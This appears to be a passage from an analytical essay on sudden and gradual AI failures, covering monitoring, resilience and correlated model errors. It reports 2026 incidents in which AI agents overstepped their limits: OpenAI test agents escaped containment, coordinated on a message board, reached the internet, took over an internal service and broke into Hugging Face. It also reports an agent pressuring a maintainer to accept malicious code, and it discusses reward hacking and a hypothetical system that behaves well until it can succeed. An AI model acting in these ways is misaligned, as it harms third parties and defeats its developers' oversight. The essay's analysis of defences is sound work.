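*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes when a developer can rely on correcting mistakes after they happen. It defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The developer then doesn't have to foresee every difficult case. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the total harm becomes large.

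In the formal version, the goal is to lose no more than about ρk√T over T decisions, compared with an aligned system. Here ρ is the largest difference that any single output can make to the expected value of the future, assuming the system behaves well from then on, and k is the delay, measured in decisions, before the developer can train on a decision's results.

Suppose ρ is 1 and k is 100, and ignore constant factors. After 10,000 decisions, the permitted loss is 100 × √10,000, or 10,000. That averages 1 per decision, the worst possible result, so the bound rules nothing out. After 100 million decisions, the permitted loss is 1 million, or 0.01 per decision. Early mistakes matter less and less because √T grows more slowly than T.

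A decisive failure breaks the assumption because ρ may be as large as everything at stake. Faster retraining lowers k, but even retraining after every decision would be too late if the first bad decision were the catastrophe. Christiano also has to assume that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

The assumption fits cumulative harm much better, but such harm can still occur. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces", he writes, if people could not understand what each piece did. His argument also starts from a perfect measure of how good each output is, and he accepts that nobody can compute one, partly because some results take years to appear. The mathematical proof covers a simpler class of training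 problems than neural networks. He expects a similar result for neural networks but can't prove it.

The 99.3% figure in the sampling example depends on the same ability to recognise a bad act. If a reviewer would accept a slightly misleading answer, reading all 500 answers would catch no more of them than reading five. A later reviewer of Christiano's post considers the low-stakes problem largely solved by existing training techniques, though without anything close to a formal proof. Even if that is right, retraining corrects bad behaviour, and it would have nothing to correct in a model that replaces a dismissed accountant and does the work well.

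### What people monitor now

The study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations is an example of monitoring AI use. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September and contains an AI-generated summary of the breaches by Anthropic's models between April and July. Anthropic had already disclosed them on 30 July. A public monitor can show whether known incidents are becoming more common, but it can't warn of incidents that companies haven't noticed or disclosed.

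Governments also track the abilities of AI systems. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent two years studying more than 30 leading systems in subjects such as hacking, chemistry and biology. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the aim as understanding these systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

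Measures of human influence are less developed. Kulveit and colleagues propose several:

- in the economy, AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the amount they spend without supervision;
- in culture, the share of widely consumed content that people create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems become;
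- in politics, the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it, and the part AI plays in courts, policymaking and the security services.

They also want to track how changes in one area affect the others, for example through the use of AI in lobbying. But they concede there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a society serves its people. They also leave open how to tell helpful assistance from displacement. For example, a doctor might accept 95% of an AI system's suggestions whether she checks each one carefully or checks none.

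Measures of gradual disempowerment would be better at showing how exposed a society is to sudden failures than at predicting when one will happen. If the share of company spending that no person supervises rose from 1% to 30%, a single faulty model could do far more damage in an afternoon. A regulator who saw that figure rising could demand spending limits or separate approval for large payments without knowing which model would fail. So a measure designed for gradual disempowerment could also reduce the damage from a sudden failure.

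### Slower recovery and wider swings

Scientists who study tipping points, such as the collapse of a fish population, look for warning signs in how a system responds to ordinary disturbances. As the system nears the point where it can no longer recover from them, it tends to take longer to do so and to fluctuate more widely.

Suppose the volunteers on a project like curl can handle ten reports a week and normally receive five. If a burst of 20 extra reports arrives, they can work through five of the extras each week and clear the backlog in four weeks. If they normally receive nine, they can work through only one extra a week, and the same burst takes 20 weeks to clear. If they normally receive ten, they never catch up. Somebody who tracked only the usual number of reports would see it less than double, from five to nine, while the time needed to recover grew fivefold.

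In the simplest mathematical version, a fraction a of any disturbance remains after each step, and each step adds a new random shock. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the system's variance is 1/(1 − a²).

| Fraction remaining after each step (a) | Steps until a tenth of a disturbance remains | Variance of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 50 |

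Watching trends gives no warning when a shock comes from outside the system and is large enough to wreck it whatever its condition. PocketOS's earlier data, for example, would have shown no fluctuations or other signs that the agent was about to delete the database, because the data played no part in causing the deletion.

Kasirzadeh's perfect storm is partly gradual and partly sudden, because its final cyberattack causes a collapse only if society is already weak. Slower recovery from smaller attacks and power cuts might show that society was weakening, but not when the final attack would come. If governments acted on that warning and repaired the damage in time, the attack might cause a blackout without a collapse.

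Using them for AI would be hard. If a is 0.99 and the data are monthly, a disturbance takes 19 years to shrink to a tenth of its size, but companies release new models every few months. Fluctuations can also widen because the shocks have grown, even if resilience hasn't fallen. Kulveit and colleagues suggest research into early-warning indicators of worrying feedback loops and the thresholds beyond which people lose their influence, but they don't say which signals to look for.

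### What came before the Hugging Face intrusion

Events in 2026 provide a test of whether precursors give useful warning. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. This was small compared with any catastrophe, but it was unintended and short. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published dates for earlier unauthorised actions by their agents.

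| Unauthorised action | When the developer noticed | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|
| April: the earliest of three breaches of real organisations by Claude models during tests | 24 July | 30 July |
| 8 May: an OpenAI agent tries to get internet access and fails | No date given | 26 August |
| By 26 May: OpenAI agents reach the internet, partly by sharing information on an improvised message board | Around 26 May, by one internal team | 26 August |
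| Undated, weeks before 20 July: OpenAI's long-running model gets out of its test environment and posts its work publicly | During internal use, which OpenAI then paused | 20 July |
| 26 June: OpenAI agents take control of an internal software service | Alert on 27 June, takeover found on 5 July | 26 August |
| 11–13 July: the Hugging Face intrusion | 20 July | 21 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed a breach on 16 July |

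OpenAI spoke about the message board at a security conference on 5 August, before it published the full sequence. The independent organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The dates for May and June therefore rest on OpenAI's own account.

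Going by those dates, OpenAI had plenty of warning. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet about 46 days before the intrusion began, and the alert of 27 June came 14 days before it. Responders traced that alert to the tests and the message board, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

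There was also enough time to respond. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the test and blocked it from running again by the end of the next day. A similar decision on 27 June would have left almost two weeks to spare. But OpenAI writes in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

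On 5 July the company took the compromised service offline, and over two days it closed the routes the agents had used. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. The repair addressed how the agents had got out in June, but their continued search for ways out was the more useful warning.

Those signals are easier to see now than they were then. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended, is common in training, and staff who see it every day have reason not to stop work each time. A rule that stopped a test after any odd behaviour might stop most tests. But reaching the internet against instructions is a much rarer and more specific signal than cheating, and a company could decide in advance to stop after a single case.

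Training records might have given a slower warning. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards for it. Each reward was a small mistake, but together they may have strengthened the habit that contributed to the intrusion. Ordinary trend monitoring, a method suited to cumulative harm, could have measured how often agents did this and whether the rate was rising, and so helped to prevent a sudden intrusion.

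### What other companies could have learned

Nobody outside OpenAI could have used these warnings, because the company had not published them. On 13 May and again on 26 May, its agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July intrusion. But agents also used exposed credentials in July, so Hugging Face might have looked for such credentials and cancelled them if OpenAI had alerted it early. It is impossible to know whether Hugging Face would have found the right ones in time.

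OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July shows how quickly one company's warning can help another. Anthropic began its review two days later, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had found all three incidents by 24 July. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

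If Anthropic had found and published its April breach in May, OpenAI might have looked harder at its own agents, though the two cases were not exactly alike. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so in most cases the models mistook real targets for part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents got past working barriers, so a company that checked its network settings after reading about the Anthropic case might have found them correct.

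Trends are also hard to identify from so few incidents. In Anthropic's three cases, the oldest model kept attacking after it recognised that a target was real, the next persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. OpenAI found something closer to the opposite, as its earlier models gave up when they met a barrier, while the long-running one spent an hour finding a way through. A count of incidents would not separate better judgement in one model from greater persistence in another.

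### A trend without a date

The public did have a warning about models' abilities. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes when AISI limited how much text the model could process per task.

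In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Then two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

These revisions show how poorly such a curve predicts dates. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, about five and a half doublings from the 16 minutes at Claude Sonnet 4.5's level. Reaching 12 hours from there would take 44 months if the doubling time were eight months, but 26 months if it were 4.7. The two estimates, made three months apart, thus differ by a year and a half on when models would reach the same milestone. Claude Mythos Preview was already completing all six of the longest tasks on every attempt when AISI published. AISI describes the curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction.

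The tests also had few tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. Only six tasks lasted eight hours or more, and AISI had timed people on few of them. Without the text limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length for them. A trend can lose its value as a warning just when abilities become most dangerous, because the models reach the top of the scale. AISI is building harder tests to deal with this.

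The trend gave good warning of the kind of event to expect. In separate tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other. These networks were undefended, and the model started with access to them. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the defended systems of a real company.

The trend could not show where the intrusion would happen. AISI measured what models could do, but the intrusion also depended on tests that some agents could not complete as intended, messages from other agents, and weak barriers around the agents. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it was not among the newest models in AISI's published results.

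AISI says its evidence can't establish when AI will reach any particular threshold or how well models will do against defended systems. It advised organisations to invest in basic security immediately. A company can follow that advice without knowing when an attack will come, but on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff could not have used the trend to decide whether to stop a test.

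## Can a resilient society limit a sudden failure?

Basic security, like most measures that make a society resilient, helps whether or not anyone can predict an attack. Some of these measures make a sudden failure less likely, and the rest limit the damage if one happens. Bengio and colleagues sort them by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt before the next one.

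Suppose criminals use AI to break into a hospital's computers and lock its files. An automatic shutdown can isolate the infected machines while backup systems keep intensive care running. The hospital can then rebuild the machines from offline copies without paying a ransom.

Companies that make DNA to order can resist a biological attack by screening orders for dangerous sequences and checking who placed them. If somebody releases a pathogen anyway, early detection, contact tracing and quarantine help society absorb the attack, and stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics help it recover. Countries can then adapt by strengthening international biosecurity rules.

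The release of a pathogen may be a single act, but the harm grows over weeks, which leaves time for a response. Suppose each infected person infects an average of two others until the authorities act, and 0.8 afterwards, so that the outbreak dies out. If they act after five rounds of infection, about 190 people catch the disease. If they act after ten, about 6,100 do, which is 32 times as many.

A hospital hit by a cyberattack might have only minutes to respond, so automatic shutdown and offline copies of its data have to be in place beforehand. Reporting the attack doesn't help that hospital, but it helps others fix the same weakness, provided the first attack hasn't disabled them too.

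### Little evidence and little money

Bengio and colleagues take their examples from dangers that did not involve AI. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that resilience measures reduce vulnerability and speed recovery, but hardly anyone has tested them against AI-related harm. Some measures, such as plans for responding to a cyberattack, are relatively mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage.

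One system's resilience can also be wasted when another system it depends on is weak. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A test of the airports alone would have made air travel look more resilient than it was.

AI can strengthen defences, for example by finding flaws in software before attackers do. But attackers can use the same tools, and Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on which side gains more. They cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

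By February 2026, funding for resilience included:

- $50 million from OpenAI for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity;
- $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects;
- $2 million from Microsoft and OpenAI for a fund whose subjects include labelling AI-generated media and educating the public;
- up to £4 million from the UK's AI Security Institute, in grants of up to £200,000 each, for protecting societal systems.

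The three commitments stated in dollars total $62 million. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, about 550 times as much. Counting the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge would greatly narrow the gap, but that pledge covers several causes, and technical solutions to AI resilience are only one of them.

Most of the $62 million is also for jobs, skills and public understanding, which have more to do with gradual change than with a sudden attack. Governments pay for some defences against attacks. For example, the American defence research agency DARPA funds work on converting old computer code into a safer language. But Bengio and colleagues explain that private money is scarce because the benefits of resilience are spread across society, so no single company has much reason to pay for them. AI developers also bear only part of the cost if their systems cause harm.

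### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that society will need such measures more as AI gets cheaper to develop. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls on developers therefore have to cover more organisations, including smaller ones, and some of these will release models without safeguards.

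Bernardi and colleagues take the available AI systems as given and ask how else people could prevent or limit harm. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff. Avoidance makes the emails harder to send, for example by making staff contact details harder to find. Defence keeps emails that do arrive from leading to a theft, for example by letting few employees open sensitive files and requiring each to get a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage after a theft. If the company has kept some false documents among the real ones, a foreign government that buys them can't rely on them.

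They also apply the scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. For avoidance, regulators could restrict automation in some high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. Defence could include audits and a legal requirement for human oversight, as in a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons autonomously. As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as competition authorities intervene against companies that harm consumers.

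Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work. But the requirement for human oversight shows how one measure can address both kinds of failure. A person who has to approve a missile launch can stop it whether the AI system's judgement has worsened over years or failed that morning, as long as the person still checks. The remedy of removing an AI decision-maker is less dependable, because an agency can use it only while it has the power to do so and somebody else can do the job.

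Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, put them in place and measure whether they work. For smoking, this cycle took decades after the dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues warn that the approach may fail if harm becomes irreversible when left unchecked even briefly. To protect against a decisive failure, society would have to complete the cycle before the failure occurred.

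### Who stopped the intrusion at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of an organisation defending itself against AI agents. Both companies involved have published accounts of it, though each had an interest in making its own response look good.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face's monitoring system flagged the intrusion, using language models to pick out real threats from routine alerts. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity and started to investigate before the two companies' teams were in contact. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging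 Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The agents still had time to do a lot. They spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's reconstruction, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

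That change matters because several layers of defence may only delay a persistent attacker. If three defences each independently stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. But the attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and over 99% in 5,000. At 160 attempts an hour, 100 attempts take less than 40 minutes, and 5,000 take 31 hours. Most of the recorded actions were probably not complete attempts, so these are not the odds that Hugging Face faced. But the example shows that the same defences give far more protection if staff respond within an hour than if they respond after a weekend.

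The damage was limited but not trivial. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of at least one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and it verified that its published software was clean. Many other organisations download these files, so tampering could have spread the harm far beyond one company.

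To recover, Hugging Face closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It advised users to replace their own access tokens, brought in outside specialists and informed the police. It also used AI to analyse the record of the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It tried commercial models first, but their providers' filters blocked requests containing real attack data, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

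Hugging Face's resilience contained the intrusion into its own systems but could not protect anyone else's. From 13 to 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. They stopped only when OpenAI, their developer, shut down the tests. OpenAI then restricted access to the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training.

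The agents' aims also helped to limit the damage. They were looking for answers to a test, and Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker who had the same access and wanted to destroy data could have done so long before Monday, given that PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

### A maintainer who said no

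Another defence that held in July depended on one person. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking test 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without the classifiers that normally block misuse. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and pressured the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused.

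The institute knows of no real-world harm from these actions but treats them as a serious security incident, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. The refusal was what Bengio and colleagues call resistance, and it required no knowledge of AI safety. Maintainers review code because people also submit bad or malicious changes. One attraction of resilience is that a habit that protects against human attackers can also protect against a kind of attacker that did not exist when people developed the habit.

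But a single refusal is weak evidence of how often maintainers would catch such code. A maintainer who catches only half of all malicious changes would still have had an even chance of catching this one. The defence also relies on people having time to look carefully. Curl's maintainers were overloaded by mostly accurate reports, and an equally busy maintainer might have approved the change. Cumulative pressure of this sort can therefore make a sudden failure more likely.

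### Multiplying the layers

Everything that happened at Hugging Face was far smaller than a catastrophe. To reason about larger failures, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three steps. They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that a catastrophe starts, g is the probability that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the probability that it kills everyone if it becomes global. Prevention lowers c and response lowers g. They use "resilience" only for what lowers e, such as food stores and isolated communities, whereas the four functions of Bengio and colleagues cover parts of all three steps.

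If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, the probability of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any of the three halves that probability, so improving shelters to bring e down to 2.5% reduces the risk as much as improving laboratory safety to bring c down to 5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a planner should ask which factor is easiest to halve. The first improvements to each layer are usually the cheapest, so a large enough budget should normally be divided among all three.

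A large asteroid strike would be an exception, because the catastrophe would be global almost at once and nobody could do much to lower g. Money would do more good spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. A sudden AI failure might also leave little chance to respond. Their example is a system that unexpectedly improves itself and then kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They class it as a risk that grows through a few very large steps, which leaves few opportunities to intervene but makes each one valuable.

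Multiplying the three numbers is misleading if they come from ordinary disasters and a single cause can defeat several layers. In a hypothetical case, one catastrophe in ten comes from a cause that always becomes global and always kills everyone, while the same figures still apply to the other nine.

| Improvement | Probability of extinction without such a cause | Probability of extinction with it |
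|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100% | 1.090% |
| Halve the chance that a catastrophe starts | 0.050% | 0.545% |
| Halve the chance that an ordinary catastrophe becomes global | 0.050% | 1.045% |
| Halve the chance that an ordinary global catastrophe kills everyone | 0.050% | 1.045% |

The total risk is now almost eleven times higher. Halving the chance that a catastrophe starts still halves the total if it does so for both kinds, but improving either of the later layers against ordinary catastrophes cuts the total by only about 4%. The formula is still correct because g and e are conditional probabilities. But g is now 28% and e about 39%, and nobody could have learned those values from the nine ordinary catastrophes.

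Less extreme causes can also weaken several layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to this one, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and taking off. Another of their examples is war that hinders international cooperation. They also advise planners against storing power-cut instructions on computers. Their model leaves out most interactions between layers, a limitation they acknowledge.

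The evidence from 2026 concerns only small failures. The PocketOS and Hugging Face incidents show that a company can recover, at least in part, when the rest of society is working normally. Railway could help PocketOS, and Hugging Face could call on outside specialists, the police and eventually OpenAI. If hundreds of companies had needed the same specialists on the same weekend, most would have had to wait. Hugging Face's published software stayed clean and the maintainer refused the malicious code, which offers some hints about how to stop harm spreading from one organisation to many. No event in 2026 tested recovery from a global pandemic or the loss of a national power grid, or provided evidence about e, the chance that a global catastrophe would kill everyone.

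### An adversary that defeats every layer

Some people expect the most dangerous AI systems to defeat every layer. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to the death of everyone on Earth. People could not prepare for its plans, because they would have to anticipate something that thinks better than they do. They also could not recover and try again, because no one would be left alive.

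Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had identified part of the mechanism. A disease or a famine may miss an island or a submarine crew. But an adversary that wants nobody to survive can work out in advance where people will hide and how they plan to recover. Shelters and stockpiles that would work well against a natural pandemic might then become targets. If every catastrophe came from such an adversary, g and e would both be 100% and the probability of extinction would equal c, so only prevention would reduce it.

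One reply is that such an adversary would not start with that much power. It would need computers, money and some way of acting in the physical world, and society can make all of these harder to get. Bernardi and colleagues recommend limiting access to key resources as a form of avoidance. Better security and DNA screening would raise the ability an AI system needs to do catastrophic harm, and might expose systems that try too early. The agents in July, for example, were capable enough to break into a company but not to avoid notice.

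The weakness of this reply is that a system with good judgement might not try too early. The July agents had no long-term plan to protect, so they had little reason to hold back. A system that expected to fail might behave well until its chances improved, and people would then see no small failures to learn from. To prevent a catastrophe, they would have to discover the danger another way, such as by looking for hidden aims inside the model.

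Defenders will also have AI systems. Hugging Face used AI to detect and understand the intrusion. Bernardi and colleagues suggest giving defenders access to the most capable systems, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before similarly capable systems become widely available to attackers. This works against criminals who use older models. If the most capable system is the adversary, defenders have to rely on weaker systems or on copies of the same model, and those copies might side with the adversary. In July, agents running on two different OpenAI models took part in the intrusion, and OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another.

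Others, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who favour resilience as the main policy against AI risks, reject the premise that any AI system is likely to gain such an overwhelming advantage. If they are right, layers of protection that work against criminals, accidents and hostile states should work reasonably well against AI too. The disagreement is therefore more about how large a lead one system could gain, and how quickly, than about the value of backups or vaccines.

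Even someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has reason to build resilience against smaller disasters. In the example where one cause in ten is unstoppable, halving g for ordinary catastrophes barely changes the risk of extinction, but it prevents half of the ordinary global catastrophes, which could kill a great many people without killing everyone. Prevention is the better way to reduce the risk of extinction in this example, because no amount of preparation for ordinary catastrophes could bring the total risk below 1%.

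## Do the two kinds of safeguard help or hinder each other?

Some measures that prevent a sudden AI catastrophe make society less resilient, and some that build resilience make such a catastrophe easier to cause. Somebody dividing a budget between prevention and resilience therefore can't assume that spending on one leaves the other unchanged.

### Few holders or many

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe the conflict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. These policies are attractive if the main danger is a superintelligence that escapes control, because a government can watch a few developers more easily than thousands. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people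 and companies using AI for their own ends, and about results such as entrenched discrimination, inequality and concentrated power. They relate these risks to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but consider the risks unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

On their account, nonproliferation makes such harms worse because it reduces competition and gives the remaining developers more power. Nonproliferation can also make sudden failures more damaging. When many products run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The protection can also end suddenly if somebody leaks a model's weights, and a society that relied on it may have few other defences.

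Kapoor and Narayanan develop the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Thompson argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities its developers did not expect, so governments may have to keep some products off the market.

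Wide access is dangerous if a model can help one person cause a catastrophe. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting one in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is one in 100,000 if ten people have access, and 63% if a million do. Wide access would also strengthen defenders, but they would have to stop all but about one in 100,000 attempts to bring the risk back down to the ten-person level.

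The comparison changes if the few holders are themselves dangerous. If ten companies or governments each have a 1% chance of catastrophically abusing their position, the chance that at least one of them does so is almost 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend promoting competition and open releases cautiously, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. This advice suits competition policy better than open weights, because a published model, unlike a policy, can't be withdrawn. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, there may be no time to change course.

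### When well-tested models fail together

Testing can also make failures happen at the same time, by leading more people to rely on the same few models. Thorough tests are expensive, so strict requirements favour a few large developers, and cautious customers choose the models that did best in the tests.

Suppose 100 firms each use a different model, and each model fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. On an average day one firm has trouble, and its customers can go elsewhere. If all 100 firms switch to the same better-tested model, which fails on only 0.1% of days, the average number of failures falls by 90%. The switch reduces the cumulative harm but creates a sudden one, because all 100 firms now fail on the same day about once every three years.

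Using several developers' models might prevent this, provided the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

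When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike when models came from the same company or shared a basic design. Even after accounting for this, more accurate models made more similar errors, so choosing the best model from each of several companies may provide less variety than it seems to. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

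They also simulated hiring with 20 models and real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been poorly suited to the job, so not all of the rejections were necessarily mistakes.

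The comparison with random guessing has a similar weakness, because models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree simply because they all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Any measure of excess agreement therefore depends on how researchers define independence.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that the models' errors had correlations of 0.74–0.82. These figures overstate how far the models share a correctable flaw, because some of the shared error comes from outcomes nobody could have known. If three perfect forecasters each give an event a 50% chance, their errors will be identical whatever happens.

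Copies of one model provide even less variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68. N agents whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten of these agents are equivalent to about 1.4. The agents' joint forecasts were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

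Shared errors can also weaken the tests. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. A developer that uses one model to grade another's safety could miss a fault for the same reason.

### Safe banks in an unsafe system

Banking regulators faced a version of this problem before 2008. Their international rules, the Basel accords, dealt mainly with each bank on its own. They required a bank to hold capital (money from its owners that can absorb losses) in proportion to the risks it took. This made sense for a single bank, but it could push many banks to sell assets at the same time.

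Suppose the rule requires capital of at least 8% of assets. Ten banks each own assets of 100, paid for with 10 of capital and 90 of debt. A fall in prices costs each bank 3, which leaves assets of 97 and capital of 7, or 7.2% of assets. To get back to 8%, a bank can sell assets worth 9.5 and use the money to repay debt. If only one bank does this, prices barely move.

If all ten do so, they sell 95 between them. If this pushes prices down by another 4%, each bank loses 3.5 on the 87.5 it kept, leaving it with capital of 3.5 against assets of 84, or about 4.2%. The rule now requires it to sell almost half of what it has left. The banks have turned a modest loss into a crisis by all following a sensible rule. Forced sales were only one part of the 2008 crisis, which also involved bad mortgages and heavy short-term borrowing.

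Regulators kept the rules for individual banks and added others for the system as a whole. The Basel III agreement of 2010 introduced a buffer of extra capital that regulators can build up in good times and release in bad ones, so that banks don't all have to shrink together. In March 2020, the Bank of England cut its buffer requirement to zero so that banks could keep lending. Regulators also demanded more capital from banks whose failure would endanger others, and governments set up bodies to look for risks across the system.

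An equivalent for AI would be to keep testing each model and also limit how many hospitals, banks or power companies depend on the same one. The work on correlated errors suggests that a second company's model may be a poor backup. A person or a simple non-AI procedure would probably make different mistakes, but would work as a backup only if someone had kept practicing the skill.

### Resilience that creates new dangers

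Monitoring and resilience measures meant to address slow harm can also create a risk of sudden failure. Linking each person's chatbot conversations would show whether severe cases are concentrated in a few people, which Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell. But it would create a record of people's most private troubles, which a thief could copy in one night. A government could use the same record to identify its critics, which could add to the loss of influence that the monitoring was meant to detect.

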